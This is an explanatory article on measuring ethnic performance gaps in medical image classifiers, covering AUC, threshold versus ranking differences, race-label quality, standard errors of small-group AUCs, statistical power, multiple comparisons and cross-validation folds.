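# Ethnic performance gaps in medical imaging classifiers and the problem of small test groups

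## Image classifiers, AUC and ethnic subgroups

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and scores how likely the image is to show a given disease or finding. Hospitals have adopted these programs quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 1,247 AI-assisted medical devices by May 2025 (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*).

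Developers tend to describe a classifier with one overall performance figure, which mostly reflects whichever group supplied most of the test patients. A classifier with a good overall score can therefore miss disease more often or raise more false alarms in one ethnic group, and nobody could tell from that score. Missed findings delay treatment, and false alarms send healthy people for more tests.

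Nashnoush, D'Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, trained a model to detect airflow obstruction, the breathing problem in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, on ordinary chest X-rays from a hospital network in Ontario. The model caught 70% of the examinations with obstruction overall, 75% among White patients and 43% among Asian patients. The 95% confidence interval for Asian patients was 29% to 56%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but even the top of that range is well below the result for White patients.

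### Training and testing

A classifier learns from labelled images. Most current classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers. Training compares the network's output for each image with the label and slightly adjusts the numbers to bring the output closer to the label. The labels can be wrong. For CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the two large American chest X-ray collections used in much of the research on ethnic gaps, software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, as *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes.

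A good result on the training images is weak evidence that a network will work on new patients, because it has already adapted to those images, so researchers hold some patients back for testing. Nashnoush and colleagues split 3,537 patients into 2,263 for training, 566 for validation (the data used to choose which version of the model to keep) and 708 for the final test, with no patient in more than one set. Splitting by patient matters because two images of the same chest look alike, so training on one makes the other easier to classify. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 brainwave recordings from 30 people, which amount to only 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. The 3,273 examinations in the Ontario test set likewise amount to only 708 independent units, one for each patient. Where data are scarce, researchers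 often use cross-validation instead, dividing the data into equal parts, called folds, and using each fold once as the test set.

### Scores, thresholds and AUC

To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to pick a threshold. The product flags an image as positive if its score is at or above the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of images with the disease that the product flags. The false positive rate is the share of images without the disease that it flags. Many medical papers report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.

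For example, a product might score seven images. The three that show the disease score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four healthy ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.45, the product flags two of the three diseased images, for a sensitivity of 2/3, and two of the four healthy ones, for a false positive rate of 2/4.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In the example, no image counts as positive when the threshold is above 0.9. As the threshold falls, each diseased image it passes raises the sensitivity by a third, and each healthy image raises the false positive rate by a quarter. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against false positive rate over all these steps, and the AUC is the area under it. Here the curve has a height of 1/3 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis, 2/3 over the second quarter and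 1 over the remaining half, so the area is 1/12 + 2/12 + 6/12, or 0.75.

An easier way to get the same number is to pair every diseased image with every healthy one, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, and count how often the diseased image scores higher. The diseased image at 0.9 scores higher in all four of its pairs, the one at 0.6 in three and the one at 0.4 in two, which gives 9 of 12, or 0.75. A tie would count as half. The AUC is the chance that a random diseased image scores higher than a random healthy one. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) sets out this interpretation. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

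### Ranking differences and threshold differences

Suppose the same classifier gives a second group of patients scores that are all 0.2 lower, perhaps because their hospital uses a different X-ray machine. The order of the images stays the same, so the AUC does too, but fewer images reach the unchanged threshold of 0.45. In the table, group A is the original example and group B is the shifted copy. Group C has the same scores as A except that one diseased image has dropped from 0.4 to 0.25.

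| Group | Positive images | Negative images | AUC | Sensitivity at 0.45 | False positive rate at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.75 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| B | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| C | 0.9, 0.6, 0.25 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.67 | 2/3 | 2/4 |

Groups A and B show a threshold difference, meaning that the model separates sick from healthy equally well in both, but the shared threshold falls in a different place relative to their scores. A threshold of 0.25 for group B would give it exactly the same rates as group A. Groups A and C show a ranking difference, which the error rates at 0.45 don't reveal. It appears when the clinic wants to catch every diseased image, because doing so produces two false alarms out of four in group A and three out of four in group C.

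Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that a ranking difference requires a better model, whereas a developer can correct a threshold difference by adjusting the threshold, without retraining. They also warn against reading a false positive rate by itself. Group B has half the false positive rate of group A but also half the sensitivity, so the lower false positive rate doesn't mean that group B is treated better.

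Real data can look much like groups A and B. Bissoto and colleagues trained a classifier for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on CheXpert and found an AUC of 0.85 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients. At the shared threshold, sensitivity was 0.43 for White patients and 0.60 for Black patients, and specificity was 0.94 and 0.89 respectively. The model therefore flagged Black patients more often, whether or not they had cardiomegaly, and an audit that reported only AUC would have missed this difference.

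The usual group AUC has this blind spot because it compares patients only with others from their own group. Researchers can also compare across groups, and *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) lists several such measures alongside the within-group kind. In the toy example, group B's diseased images outscore group A's healthy images in only 6 of 12 pairs, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. Group A's diseased images outscore group B's healthy ones in 11 of 12. If a ward ranked both groups in one list by score, group B's sick patients would appear far too low, even though each group has an AUC of 0.75 on its own.

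### Why prevalence moves accuracy and leaves AUC alone

Groups also differ in prevalence, the share of their images that are positive. Accuracy, the share of all images that the product classifies correctly, depends on it. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write accuracy as a weighted mean:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

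At a prevalence of 1%, a useless rule that declares every image healthy has an accuracy of 0.99.

AUC does not depend on prevalence because it is the share of diseased-healthy pairs in which the diseased image scores higher. Duplicating every healthy image in group A leaves AUC at 0.75 (18 of 24 pairs) but lowers accuracy at the 0.45 threshold from 4/7 to 6/11. Prevalence also affects accuracy in the cardiomegaly results, where it explains roughly half of the gap between White patients (0.87) and Black patients (0.83). The rounded figures imply that about 14% of the White images and 21% of the Black images were positive. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a prevalence of 14%, accuracy for Black patients would have been about 0.85.

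AUC is unaffected by differences in prevalence between groups only if sick patients look similar across the groups and healthy patients do too. This is often not the case. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, point out that groups with poor access to care tend to arrive later, with more advanced disease. Advanced disease is easier to see, so a group can have a misleadingly high AUC because its patients were scanned late.

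### What an "ethnic group" is in these datasets

Someone has to sort the patients into ethnic groups before any of these measures can be computed, and the sorting is messier than it looks in a results table.

Most American studies take race from the hospital record. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* describes the field in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR as self-reported race. Some MIMIC-CXR patients have different values at different admissions, so Lotfinia and colleagues used each person's most frequent one. The entry may also not have come from the patient. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, review studies in which clerks filled in the field by looking at the patient or the surname. One of those studies compared the records of people admitted to two different hospitals and found that they usually agreed for White and Black patients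 but agreed poorly for everyone else.

*Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* reports a survey of 4,333 parents at three American children's health systems, which found the wrong race on record for as many as 1 in 5 children in one system and 1 in 9 in the other two. *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* reports that 42 of 561 patients at a children's hospital in Kansas City were American Indian or Alaska Native according to a survey, but only 6 were according to hospital records. If such mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's performance, they mix the groups together and usually make a real gap look smaller than it is.

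Some hospitals do not record ethnicity. Nashnoush and colleagues inferred it by matching their Ontario patients' surnames to US census lists and assigning each patient the most likely category, and they call the resulting comparisons exploratory. Dermatology datasets often record skin type instead, on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale from palest to darkest, which researchers commonly merge into types I–II, III–IV and V–VI. Skin type describes what appears in the image, but it is a poor guide to ethnicity because people of one ethnic group can have a wide range of skin types. Other studies use region or nationality. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) found that 7 of 73 healthcare AI studies used one of these, while 47 used race or ethnicity.

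Categories also transfer poorly between countries. Mahamadou and colleagues give the example of caste in South Asia, which may matter locally but is missing from American frameworks. *To which reference class do you belong?* (2024) acknowledges that "Asian" mostly means South Asian in UK Biobank, a large British research collection, but probably means East Asian in the American Human Connectome Project. British and American findings about "Asian patients" may therefore describe groups with almost no overlap in ancestry.

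Merging ethnic groups makes this worse, but researchers often have little choice because some groups are so small. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) counts 3,012 White patients and 115 Asian patients in one set of heart ultrasounds from the MIMIC project. Of the Asian patients, 66 were recorded as Chinese, 8 as Indian and one as Korean, and researchers can't compute an AUC for one patient. *Deriving Health Metrics from the Photoplethysmogram* (2026) sorts patients in Boston hospital records into broader groups. Its "Other" group combines American Indians, Pacific Islanders, multiracial patients, people recorded as "Caribbean Island" and people who declined to answer, while Middle Eastern patients count as White. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) also uses records from a Boston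 hospital, but counts Caribbean patients as Black.

Movva and colleagues measured the performance differences that broad ethnic categories hide by comparing risk scores across 26 fine-grained groups in 418,000 emergency visits. For several outcomes and measures, performance varied more among the five groups inside "Asian" than among the Asian, Black, White and Hispanic categories. They tested three machine learning models in each of these four broad categories. In all twelve combinations of model and category, at least one fine-grained group had a significantly different false positive rate from its parent category, and in six, at least one had a significantly different AUC. The scores used vital signs, symptoms and patient history, so the result does not carry over directly to images, though there is no obvious reason images would be exempt.

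A performance gap between racial groups may have causes other than biology. The US government's 2024 standard, quoted by Tsalidis and colleagues, calls its categories "sociopolitical constructs" and disclaims any biological or genetic definition. *Heart Failure Among Asian American Subpopulations* calls race a poor proxy for genetics and urges doctors not to treat Asian Americans as one group when they assess heart risk. Neural networks can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray with surprising accuracy, although radiologists cannot, but *RadDiff* (2026) attributes this largely to non-biological cues in the images. Race in hospital records is also associated with age, insurance, the imaging machine, the ward and waiting time, any of which may explain a gap by race.

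### Ways to state a gap

Researchers report performance gaps in at least three ways, which can give different numbers for the same results. Many compare two named groups. Nashnoush and colleagues chose White patients, the largest group, as the reference in advance and reported a difference in sensitivity of −0.32 for Asian patients, where the negative sign means that sensitivity was lower for them. Others subtract the worst group's score from the best group's. Lotfinia and colleagues do this for every model they test, and they report the highest and lowest groups separately because the difference alone doesn't identify them. Bissoto and colleagues test each group against everyone else in the data, which gives every group a comparison but makes the result depend on which other patients are in the test set.

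In their cardiomegaly results, sensitivity was 0.17 higher for Black patients than for White patients, but only 0.13 higher than for the whole test set, because White patients make up more than half of it. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) collects other summary measures of group differences from papers and software tools, including the ratio of best to worst and the average distance from the mean.

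The difference between the best and worst group AUCs needs the most care. It can never be negative, and it comes out above zero even when the model works equally well for every group, because each group's AUC is estimated with some error from a limited sample of patients. Smaller groups tend to produce larger gaps by chance.

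## Statistical theory: how uncertain an AUC is in a small group

The size of these chance gaps depends on the standard error of each group's AUC. The standard error is the typical distance between the AUC in the test sample and the AUC that the same model would reach on an unlimited number of patients from that group. It usually depends far more on the number of positive images in the group than on the size of the test set, because positive images tend to be scarcer than negative ones.

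Each diseased image outscores some share of the healthy ones (4/4, 3/4 and 2/4 in the toy example), and the AUC is the average of these shares. In a group with ten diseased images, each share has a weight of one tenth. If the model ranks one diseased image below every healthy image instead of above them all, the AUC drops by 0.10. With 400 diseased images, the same mistake lowers it by 0.0025. Testing more healthy patients makes each of the ten shares more precise, but it gives no information about how the model would score an eleventh diseased patient.

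### The Hanley-McNeil formula

*The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* turns this into a formula. Write A for the true AUC, P for the number of positive images and N for the number of negative images. Then

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (N − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (P × N)

The AUC is an average over P × N pairs, and A(1 − A) is the variance of a single pair's result, which is 1 if the diseased image gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. This would be the only term if no patient appeared in more than one pair. But each image appears in many pairs, so the pairs' results are correlated, and the other two terms account for that.

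Q1 is the chance that two random diseased images both score higher than the same random healthy image. It would equal A² if the two comparisons were independent, but it is larger because some healthy images look suspicious and score higher than many diseased images. After division by P × N, the Q1 term is roughly (Q1 − A²)/N, so it shrinks only as the group gains healthy images. Q2 is the chance that one random diseased image scores higher than two random healthy ones. It exceeds A² because some diseased images are hard to spot and score lower than many healthy images. Its term is roughly (Q2 − A²)/P, so it shrinks only as the group gains diseased images.

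The exact values of Q1 and Q2 depend on how the scores are distributed. Hanley and McNeil found that the AUC alone predicts the standard error well for several common distributions, and they adopted the values for exponentially distributed scores, which are simple and err slightly on the cautious side:

Q1 = A / (2 − A) and Q2 = 2A² / (1 + A)

In a check on 109 CT scans that a radiologist had rated for abnormality, the formula gave a standard error of 0.0307, compared with 0.0296 from a more laborious method that fits the whole curve.

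Suppose the true AUC is 0.85. Then A(1 − A) is 0.1275, Q1 − A² is 0.0166 and Q2 − A² is 0.0586. For a group of 50 patients with one image each, 10 of them positive, the numerator of the formula is 0.128 + 0.150 + 2.285 = 2.56. Dividing by 10 × 40 gives a variance of 0.0064, so the standard error is 0.080. The 2.285 term, which is the one for the ten diseased images, makes up 89% of the total.

The table repeats the calculation for other groups. In each row, the comparison group has 2,000 patients, 400 of them positive, and both groups' standard errors are calculated at an AUC of 0.85.

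| Patients in the smaller group | Positive images | Standard error of its AUC | 95% interval for the difference between groups | Chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.080 | ±0.159 | 9% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.077 | ±0.152 | 10% |
| 200 | 40 | 0.040 | ±0.082 | 22% |
| 500 | 100 | 0.025 | ±0.055 | 43% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 0.013 | ±0.035 | 81% |

The second row is the one to remember. Adding 1,950 healthy patients to the group of 50 barely improves the estimate.

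### Power

The last column of the table is the power of the comparison, the probability of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists. In a conventional test, a difference is significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the group of 50, the standard error of the difference is √(0.080² + 0.0125²) = 0.081, so the observed gap has to exceed 0.159 to be significant. If the true gap is 0.05, this happens only about 9% of the time.

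Low power also distorts the findings that do reach significance. In this example, every significant gap is at least three times the true one, because anything smaller fails the test. About one in twenty significant gaps also points in the wrong direction, so the model appears to work better for the group for which it works worse. If journals and authors picked the significant results from many small comparisons, the literature would contain many gaps that are much too large.

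Researchers usually aim for 80% power. To detect a gap of 0.05 with that power, the standard error of the difference has to fall to about 0.018. The larger group's standard error is 0.0125, so the smaller group's can be at most 0.0127, which requires about 1,940 patients, 388 of them positive. If the smaller group's true AUC is 0.80, its standard error is larger and the requirement rises to about 2,400 patients. Hanley and McNeil's table is close to this, listing 463 diseased and 463 healthy images in each group to distinguish an AUC of 0.80 from one of 0.85 with a slightly more lenient one-sided test.

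Even if the majority group were so large that its AUC had no error, the comparison would still need nearly 1,000 minority patients at the same prevalence of 20%. Rarer findings require more patients. At a prevalence of 2%, with the original comparison group of 2,000, the minority group needs about 18,000.

### A real case: two kinds of heart failure

*Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to tell two kinds of heart failure apart. In heart failure with reduced ejection fraction (HFrEF), the main pumping chamber ejects less than 40% of its blood at each beat. In heart failure with preserved ejection fraction (HFpEF), it ejects at least half but relaxes poorly. The two need different treatment, and doctors normally tell them apart with an ultrasound scan. The data were 3,853 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, one per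 hospital admission, labelled by type of heart failure using diagnosis codes.

In a test set of 50 Black and 243 White patients, the network reached an AUC of 0.736 for Black patients (95% interval 0.598 to 0.870) and 0.612 for White patients (0.538 to 0.683). Shu and colleagues describe the difference of 0.124 as a race-associated disparity.

A rough interval for the gap can be calculated from the published intervals. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.069 for Black patients and 0.037 for White patients. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a similar figure for Black patients, 0.071 to 0.079 depending on which kind of heart failure counts as positive, if the test patients had the same mix of the two kinds as the whole dataset. The standard error of the gap is √(0.069² + 0.037²) = 0.079, which gives a margin of 1.96 standard errors, or 0.154, and a 95%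 interval from about −0.03 to 0.28.

This interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with a network that works equally well for both groups, or even slightly better for White patients. They are just as compatible with a very large gap of 0.25. It would therefore be wrong to cite the study as evidence either that such models favour Black patients or that race makes no difference. If the true gap were exactly 0.124, a study of this size would detect it only about 35% of the time. With the same White patients, 80% power would require about 400 Black patients, but the entire dataset has only 582 X-rays of Black patients, most of which the network needed for training.

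### Two groups are not like two models

The calculation above adds the two squared standard errors, which is right for two groups and wrong for two models tested on the same patients. The general formula is

SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

where r is the correlation between the two AUC estimates. If two models score the same X-rays, an unusually difficult set of patients lowers both AUCs, so r is positive and much of the error cancels. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), a follow-up to the original formula, provides a table for estimating r from the paired ratings. With two standard errors of 0.08 and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.05. Without the correlation it is 0.11.

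The Black and White groups contain different patients, so the errors in their AUCs don't cancel and r is zero. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), who present *meval*, a software toolbox for comparing subgroups in medical imaging, point out that most of the literature on comparing performance is about two models on one test set. Its methods don't carry over to comparisons between groups, and its sample size estimates are too low for them.

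The heart failure study contains both kinds of comparison. Shu and colleagues combined the X-ray network with a second model that used age, sex, race and other illnesses. Compared with an improved version of the X-ray network, the AUC for White patients rose from 0.647 to 0.736 and the AUC for Black patients fell from 0.777 to 0.712, so the gap shrank from 0.130 to 0.024 and changed direction. Testing whether the gap shrank involves comparing two models on the same patients, so a paired analysis, which Shu and colleagues carried out, can be more precise than the separate intervals suggest. The gap in the final model is a difference between two groups of people, and the same rough method as before gives it an interval from −0.18 to 0.13. The estimate of 0.024 is therefore weak evidence about whether the final model is fair.

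The confidence interval for the difference between two AUCs is the right one for comparing groups. Many readers instead check whether the groups' separate intervals overlap, which is stricter than necessary. With equal standard errors, the two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors, but a gap of 2.77 standard errors is already significant at the 5% level.

### Where the usual intervals break down

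All of this assumes that the standard errors are trustworthy. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) judge a method for calculating confidence intervals first by its coverage, which is how often its intervals contain the true value over many repeated test sets. For a 95% interval, coverage should be 95%. Across 24 medical imaging tasks, they found that reliable intervals needed anywhere from a few dozen cases to several thousand, depending on the measure and the task. Minority groups in test sets are often at the low end of that range or below it.

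The Hanley-McNeil formula has a weakness of its own, which is that it assumes a distribution of scores. Brunner and Konietschke (2024), in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, object that other distributions can produce a larger variance than the exponential one, so the formula isn't the safe choice that its inventors intended. The true ceiling has been in the literature since the 1950s, when Birnbaum and Klose (1957), in *Bounds for the Variance of the Mann-Whitney Statistic*, published limits on the variance for any continuous distribution of scores. The upper limit is

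SE² ≤ A(1 − A) / m

where m is the number of positive or negative images, whichever is smaller. For an AUC of 0.85 and ten positive images, the largest possible standard error is 0.113, compared with 0.080 from the Hanley-McNeil formula.

The ceiling could plausibly be reached in practice. Suppose 85% of diseased patients have an obvious form of the disease, which the model scores above every healthy image, and the other 15% have a subtle form, which it scores below every healthy image. The AUC is then the share of diseased patients with the obvious form. A sample of ten diseased patients could plausibly contain no subtle cases, or as many as four.

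Lotfinia and colleagues compared the two formulas by simulating studies with known true AUCs. When all groups had the same true AUC, a test using the Hanley-McNeil variance gave false alarms in up to 31% of studies, against an intended 5%. The rate was highest for hit-or-miss scores. With the upper bound, the false alarm rate never exceeded 8.6%, but the test also missed more real gaps. When one group's true AUC was 0.10 lower, the test detected the gap in a median of 37% of studies with the bound and 71% with the Hanley-McNeil variance.

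Most software uses DeLong's method, which avoids assuming a distribution by estimating the variance from the spread of the individual shares described at the start of this section. Ten diseased images provide only ten shares. If all ten happen to be easy cases, their shares are nearly the same, so the AUC comes out high and the estimated standard error comes out low. The interval is therefore narrowest when the AUC is most overestimated. If the model ranks every diseased image above every healthy one, the AUC is 1.0, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 1.0 to 1.0. André and colleagues warn that such single-point intervals hide the uncertainty about patients outside the sample.

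Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, simulated 10,000 small studies per setting. With 20 diseased and 20 healthy patients and a true AUC of 0.9, the untransformed 95% Mann-Whitney interval, which coincides with DeLong's, contained the true value in 89% of the studies. Its coverage was close to 95% only with 200 patients and a true AUC of 0.7. Coverage stayed close to 95% when the interval was calculated on a logarithmic scale, which keeps the limits between 0 and 1. However, this method can't produce an interval when the observed AUC is exactly 1.

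Kottas and colleagues also tried simple intervals that need only the AUC and the total number of patients. These did tolerably well with equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, but their median coverage fell to 76–78% with nine healthy patients for every diseased one, because the total is a poor guide to precision when one class is rare. Ethnic groups in screening data typically have an even higher ratio of healthy to diseased patients.

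The bootstrap, which Shu and colleagues used, draws a new sample of the same size from the test group at random, with replacement, and computes its AUC. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This needs no formula, but the resamples can contain only patients who are already in the group. If the ten diseased patients include no subtle case, neither will any resample, and the interval will be too narrow for the same reason as DeLong's. If the model separates the group perfectly, the interval again runs from 1.0 to 1.0.

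When a finding is very rare, some resamples contain no positive images and so have no AUC. This happens in 13% of resamples if 2 of 50 patients are positive, and in 36% if only one is. When Lotfinia and colleagues divided X-rays by hospital, camera view and age band as well as race, a median of only 258 of 1,000 resamples had positive and negative images in every subdivision. Sutariya and Petersen's software draws positive and negative patients separately when there are few of them, which keeps the AUC defined. For groups of 50 or fewer, and for an AUC of exactly 1.0, it also replaces DeLong's interval with a different one. Neither step adds information about patients missing from the test set.

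### Three ways to find a gap that isn't there

Even with correct standard errors, a study can report gaps that don't exist, most commonly by treating the observed difference between the best and worst groups as real. If a model has the same true AUC in the group of 50 patients and the group of 2,000 from the table, chance alone will still make the observed AUCs differ by 0.065 on average. Researchers have to compare an observed gap with this expected gap before they can interpret it.

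The gap expected by chance also grows with the number of groups, since more groups mean more chances of an unusually high or low result. With a standard error of 0.04 in each group, the expected gap is 0.045 for two groups, 0.082 for four and 0.123 for ten. Splitting patients into more groups is often right for other reasons, but it will produce larger gaps for the same model, and the smaller size of each group will enlarge them further.

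Lotfinia and colleagues estimate the gap expected by chance from the data. They resample the patients many times, and in each resample they subtract from every group's AUC the value that the group had in the full test set. This removes any real difference between the groups and leaves only the random variation. The average best-to-worst difference in what remains is the gap expected by chance. Its standard deviation over the resamples, s, gives the critical value, the smallest observed gap that the test would call significant:

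critical value = gap expected by chance + 1.645 × s

The formula assumes that chance gaps follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true because gaps can't fall below zero. For the two groups of 50 and 2,000, it gives a threshold of 0.145, while the exact threshold is 0.159. Lotfinia and colleagues use the formula to describe the sensitivity of a test and base the verdict on the resamples.

They also applied a simpler version to 34 published AUC gaps between groups defined by race, sex, age or skin tone. One gap was significant with the Hanley-McNeil variance, and none was with the upper bound. For example, one study comparing three racial groups in CheXpert reported a gap of 0.010, which was smaller than the 0.017 expected by chance.

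Making many comparisons also produces false gaps. A chest X-ray study with 13 findings and four ethnic groups has six pairs of groups for each finding, or 78 comparisons. If the model has no real gaps, testing each comparison at the 5% level will flag about four of them. A paper that reports only those four would seem to show strong evidence of bias.

Researchers can make the test stricter to allow for this. The Holm-Bonferroni correction, which Sutariya and Petersen use, limits the chance of even one false alarm in the whole set. It requires the most extreme of 78 results to have a p value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups are truly equal) below 0.05/78, or about 0.0006, and then relaxes the requirement step by step for the others. Lotfinia and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results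 and is usually less strict. Both corrections reduce power, the chance of detecting a true gap. With 2,000 patients and 400 positive images in each of two groups, a single test has an 81% chance of detecting a true AUC gap of 0.05, but only about a 28% chance at the strictest Holm-Bonferroni threshold.

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if it counts all of them. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results, because the researcher has then informally made many comparisons and will correct for only a few. To reduce the number of tests, they compare each group with the patients outside it instead of testing every pair.

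Repeated X-rays of the same patient are the remaining source of false alarms, and they are easy to miss because they make the test set look larger. Hospital patients often have several X-rays, as many in the Ontario test set did. Suppose the 50 patients in the small group had four X-rays each, all with the same label. The formula would then use 40 positive and 160 negative images and give a standard error of 0.040. But if the model gives all four images of a patient nearly the same score, the extra images add almost no information and the true standard error is still 0.080. A test against a much larger group would then give a false alarm about one time in three. The actual effect is smaller because real images of one patient are less alike than this, but Lotfinia and colleagues found by experiment that counting images as if they were patients produced many more false alarms than resampling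 whole patients.

### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

After such corrections, many comparisons are not significant, and researchers then tend to report that the model performed equally well in all groups. This is usually unjustified for small groups. With 50 patients and ten positive images, 91 of 100 studies would miss a true gap of 0.05, and a claim of equal performance would be wrong in each of them. Hanley and McNeil warned in 1982 that a small study without a significant difference may well have missed a real one.

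The critical value is the smallest observed gap that the test would count as significant. For race gaps in AUC on MIMIC-CXR, Lotfinia and colleagues report a median critical value of 0.082, so "no significant difference" means only that the observed gap was less than about 0.08. When they made the comparison fairer by comparing patients within the same hospital, camera view and age band, the critical value rose to 0.143 because each subdivision held fewer patients. That comparison would often have missed a true gap of 0.10.

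To support a claim of equality, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter and then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside that margin. This takes more data than finding a gap. Two groups of 2,000 patients with 400 positive images each give an interval of ±0.035 around the observed gap, so researchers can rule out a gap of 0.05 only if the observed gap is smaller than 0.015.

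## What the spread across cross-validation folds shows

Few datasets contain 2,000 patients from a minority group, so researchers often use cross-validation, which lets them test on every patient they have. They tend to report each group's result as a mean and standard deviation across folds, such as 0.85 ± 0.17. The standard deviation is not a margin of error, though the ± sign makes it look like one.

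### How k-fold cross-validation works

In k-fold cross-validation, k is the number of folds, usually five or ten. With five folds, the researcher randomly divides the patients into five equal groups, keeping all images of one patient together. One model trains on folds 2 to 5 and then scores the images in fold 1, which it did not train on. A second model starts from scratch, trains on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5, and scores fold 2. After five rounds, each patient has been scored exactly once, by one of the five models.

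In each of the five folds, the researcher computes a separate AUC for each ethnic group. The published table usually shows the mean of each group's five AUCs and their standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a single fold's AUC from the mean. A hospital would not normally use any of the five models. Developers tend to train a final model on all the data, which leaves no patients to test it on.

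### Fifty patients in five folds

The earlier group of 50 patients had 10 positive images and a true AUC of 0.85. Five balanced folds hold 2 positive and 8 negative images each, or 16 pairs, so without ties a fold's AUC can only be a multiple of 1/16. If the model ranks 16, 15, 15, 13 and 9 of the 16 pairs correctly in the five folds, the fold AUCs are 1.00, 0.94, 0.94, 0.81 and 0.56, with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.17.

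The AUC of 0.56 is an ordinary result for so few images, even though it looks like a failure. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, each fold's AUC has a standard error of 0.19 even if all five models are equally good. The average of the five has a standard error of 0.19/√5, or 0.083, which is no better than the 0.080 from testing one model on all 50 patients. Cross-validation is more precise than holding out a single fifth of the data, which would leave a standard error of 0.19, but its precision is still limited by having only ten diseased patients.

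The table shows the same 50 patients split into other numbers of folds. It assumes that every model has a true AUC of 0.85 and that the folds are independent, which is optimistic.

| Folds | Positive and negative images in each | Typical spread of the fold AUCs | Standard error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 and 20 | 0.11 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 2 and 8 | 0.19 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 1 and 4 | 0.28 | 0.087 |

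Using ten folds instead of two more than doubles the spread, although the evidence about the group hardly changes. Two papers that report ±0.11 and ±0.28 for the same patients may differ only in how many folds they used.

The standard deviation is itself a rough estimate because it comes from only five fold AUCs. If fold AUCs followed a bell curve with a true standard deviation of 0.19, the standard deviation calculated in a study would usually fall between about 0.06 and 0.31. A small group can therefore have a reassuringly small spread by chance.

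All of this assumes that the folds are balanced by disease within the group. If each fold gets ten of the group's patients at random, 38% of splits leave at least one fold without a positive patient from the group, so the group's AUC can't be calculated in that fold. Balancing by disease only across the whole dataset doesn't prevent this, because the group's ten positive patients can still land in any fold. In a large dataset, the chance that some fold gets none of them is about 48%. The researcher then has to drop that fold, along with the group's healthy patients in it, or split again.

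### Averaging, pooling and repeating

Averaging the fold AUCs has the advantage of comparing only patients scored by the same model, as would happen in a clinic. It uses just 80 of the 400 possible pairs in the group of 50, but the table shows that this loses little precision. Its main weakness is that every fold counts equally, so in an unbalanced split a fold with one positive image has as much influence as a fold with four.

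Averaging also exaggerates the gap when researchers compute it within each fold first. Suppose the group of 50 and the group of 2,000 have the same true AUC. Subtracting the worse group's AUC from the better group's in each fold and averaging the five differences gives a gap of about 0.15 by chance alone. These differences can't be negative, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Averaging each group's AUCs across the folds before taking the difference gives about 0.07.

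Pooling puts all 50 scores into one ROC curve, which avoids computing a separate AUC on each tiny fold. Every fold contributes, even one without a positive image, and all 400 pairs of positive and negative images count. But 320 of those pairs compare scores from two different models, which may not use the same scale. If one model gives a diseased patient 0.5 and a healthy patient 0.3, and another gives 0.9 and 0.7, each ranks its own patients perfectly. The pooled AUC is only 3/4, because the first diseased patient (0.5) scores below the second healthy one (0.7).

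When a test fold has unusually many diseased patients, fewer are left for training, and a model trained on fewer diseased patients tends to give lower scores. Diseased patients then get low scores because of the split, and the pooled AUC falls below what any of the models would achieve. A group with uneven folds could appear to do worse than another group for this reason alone.

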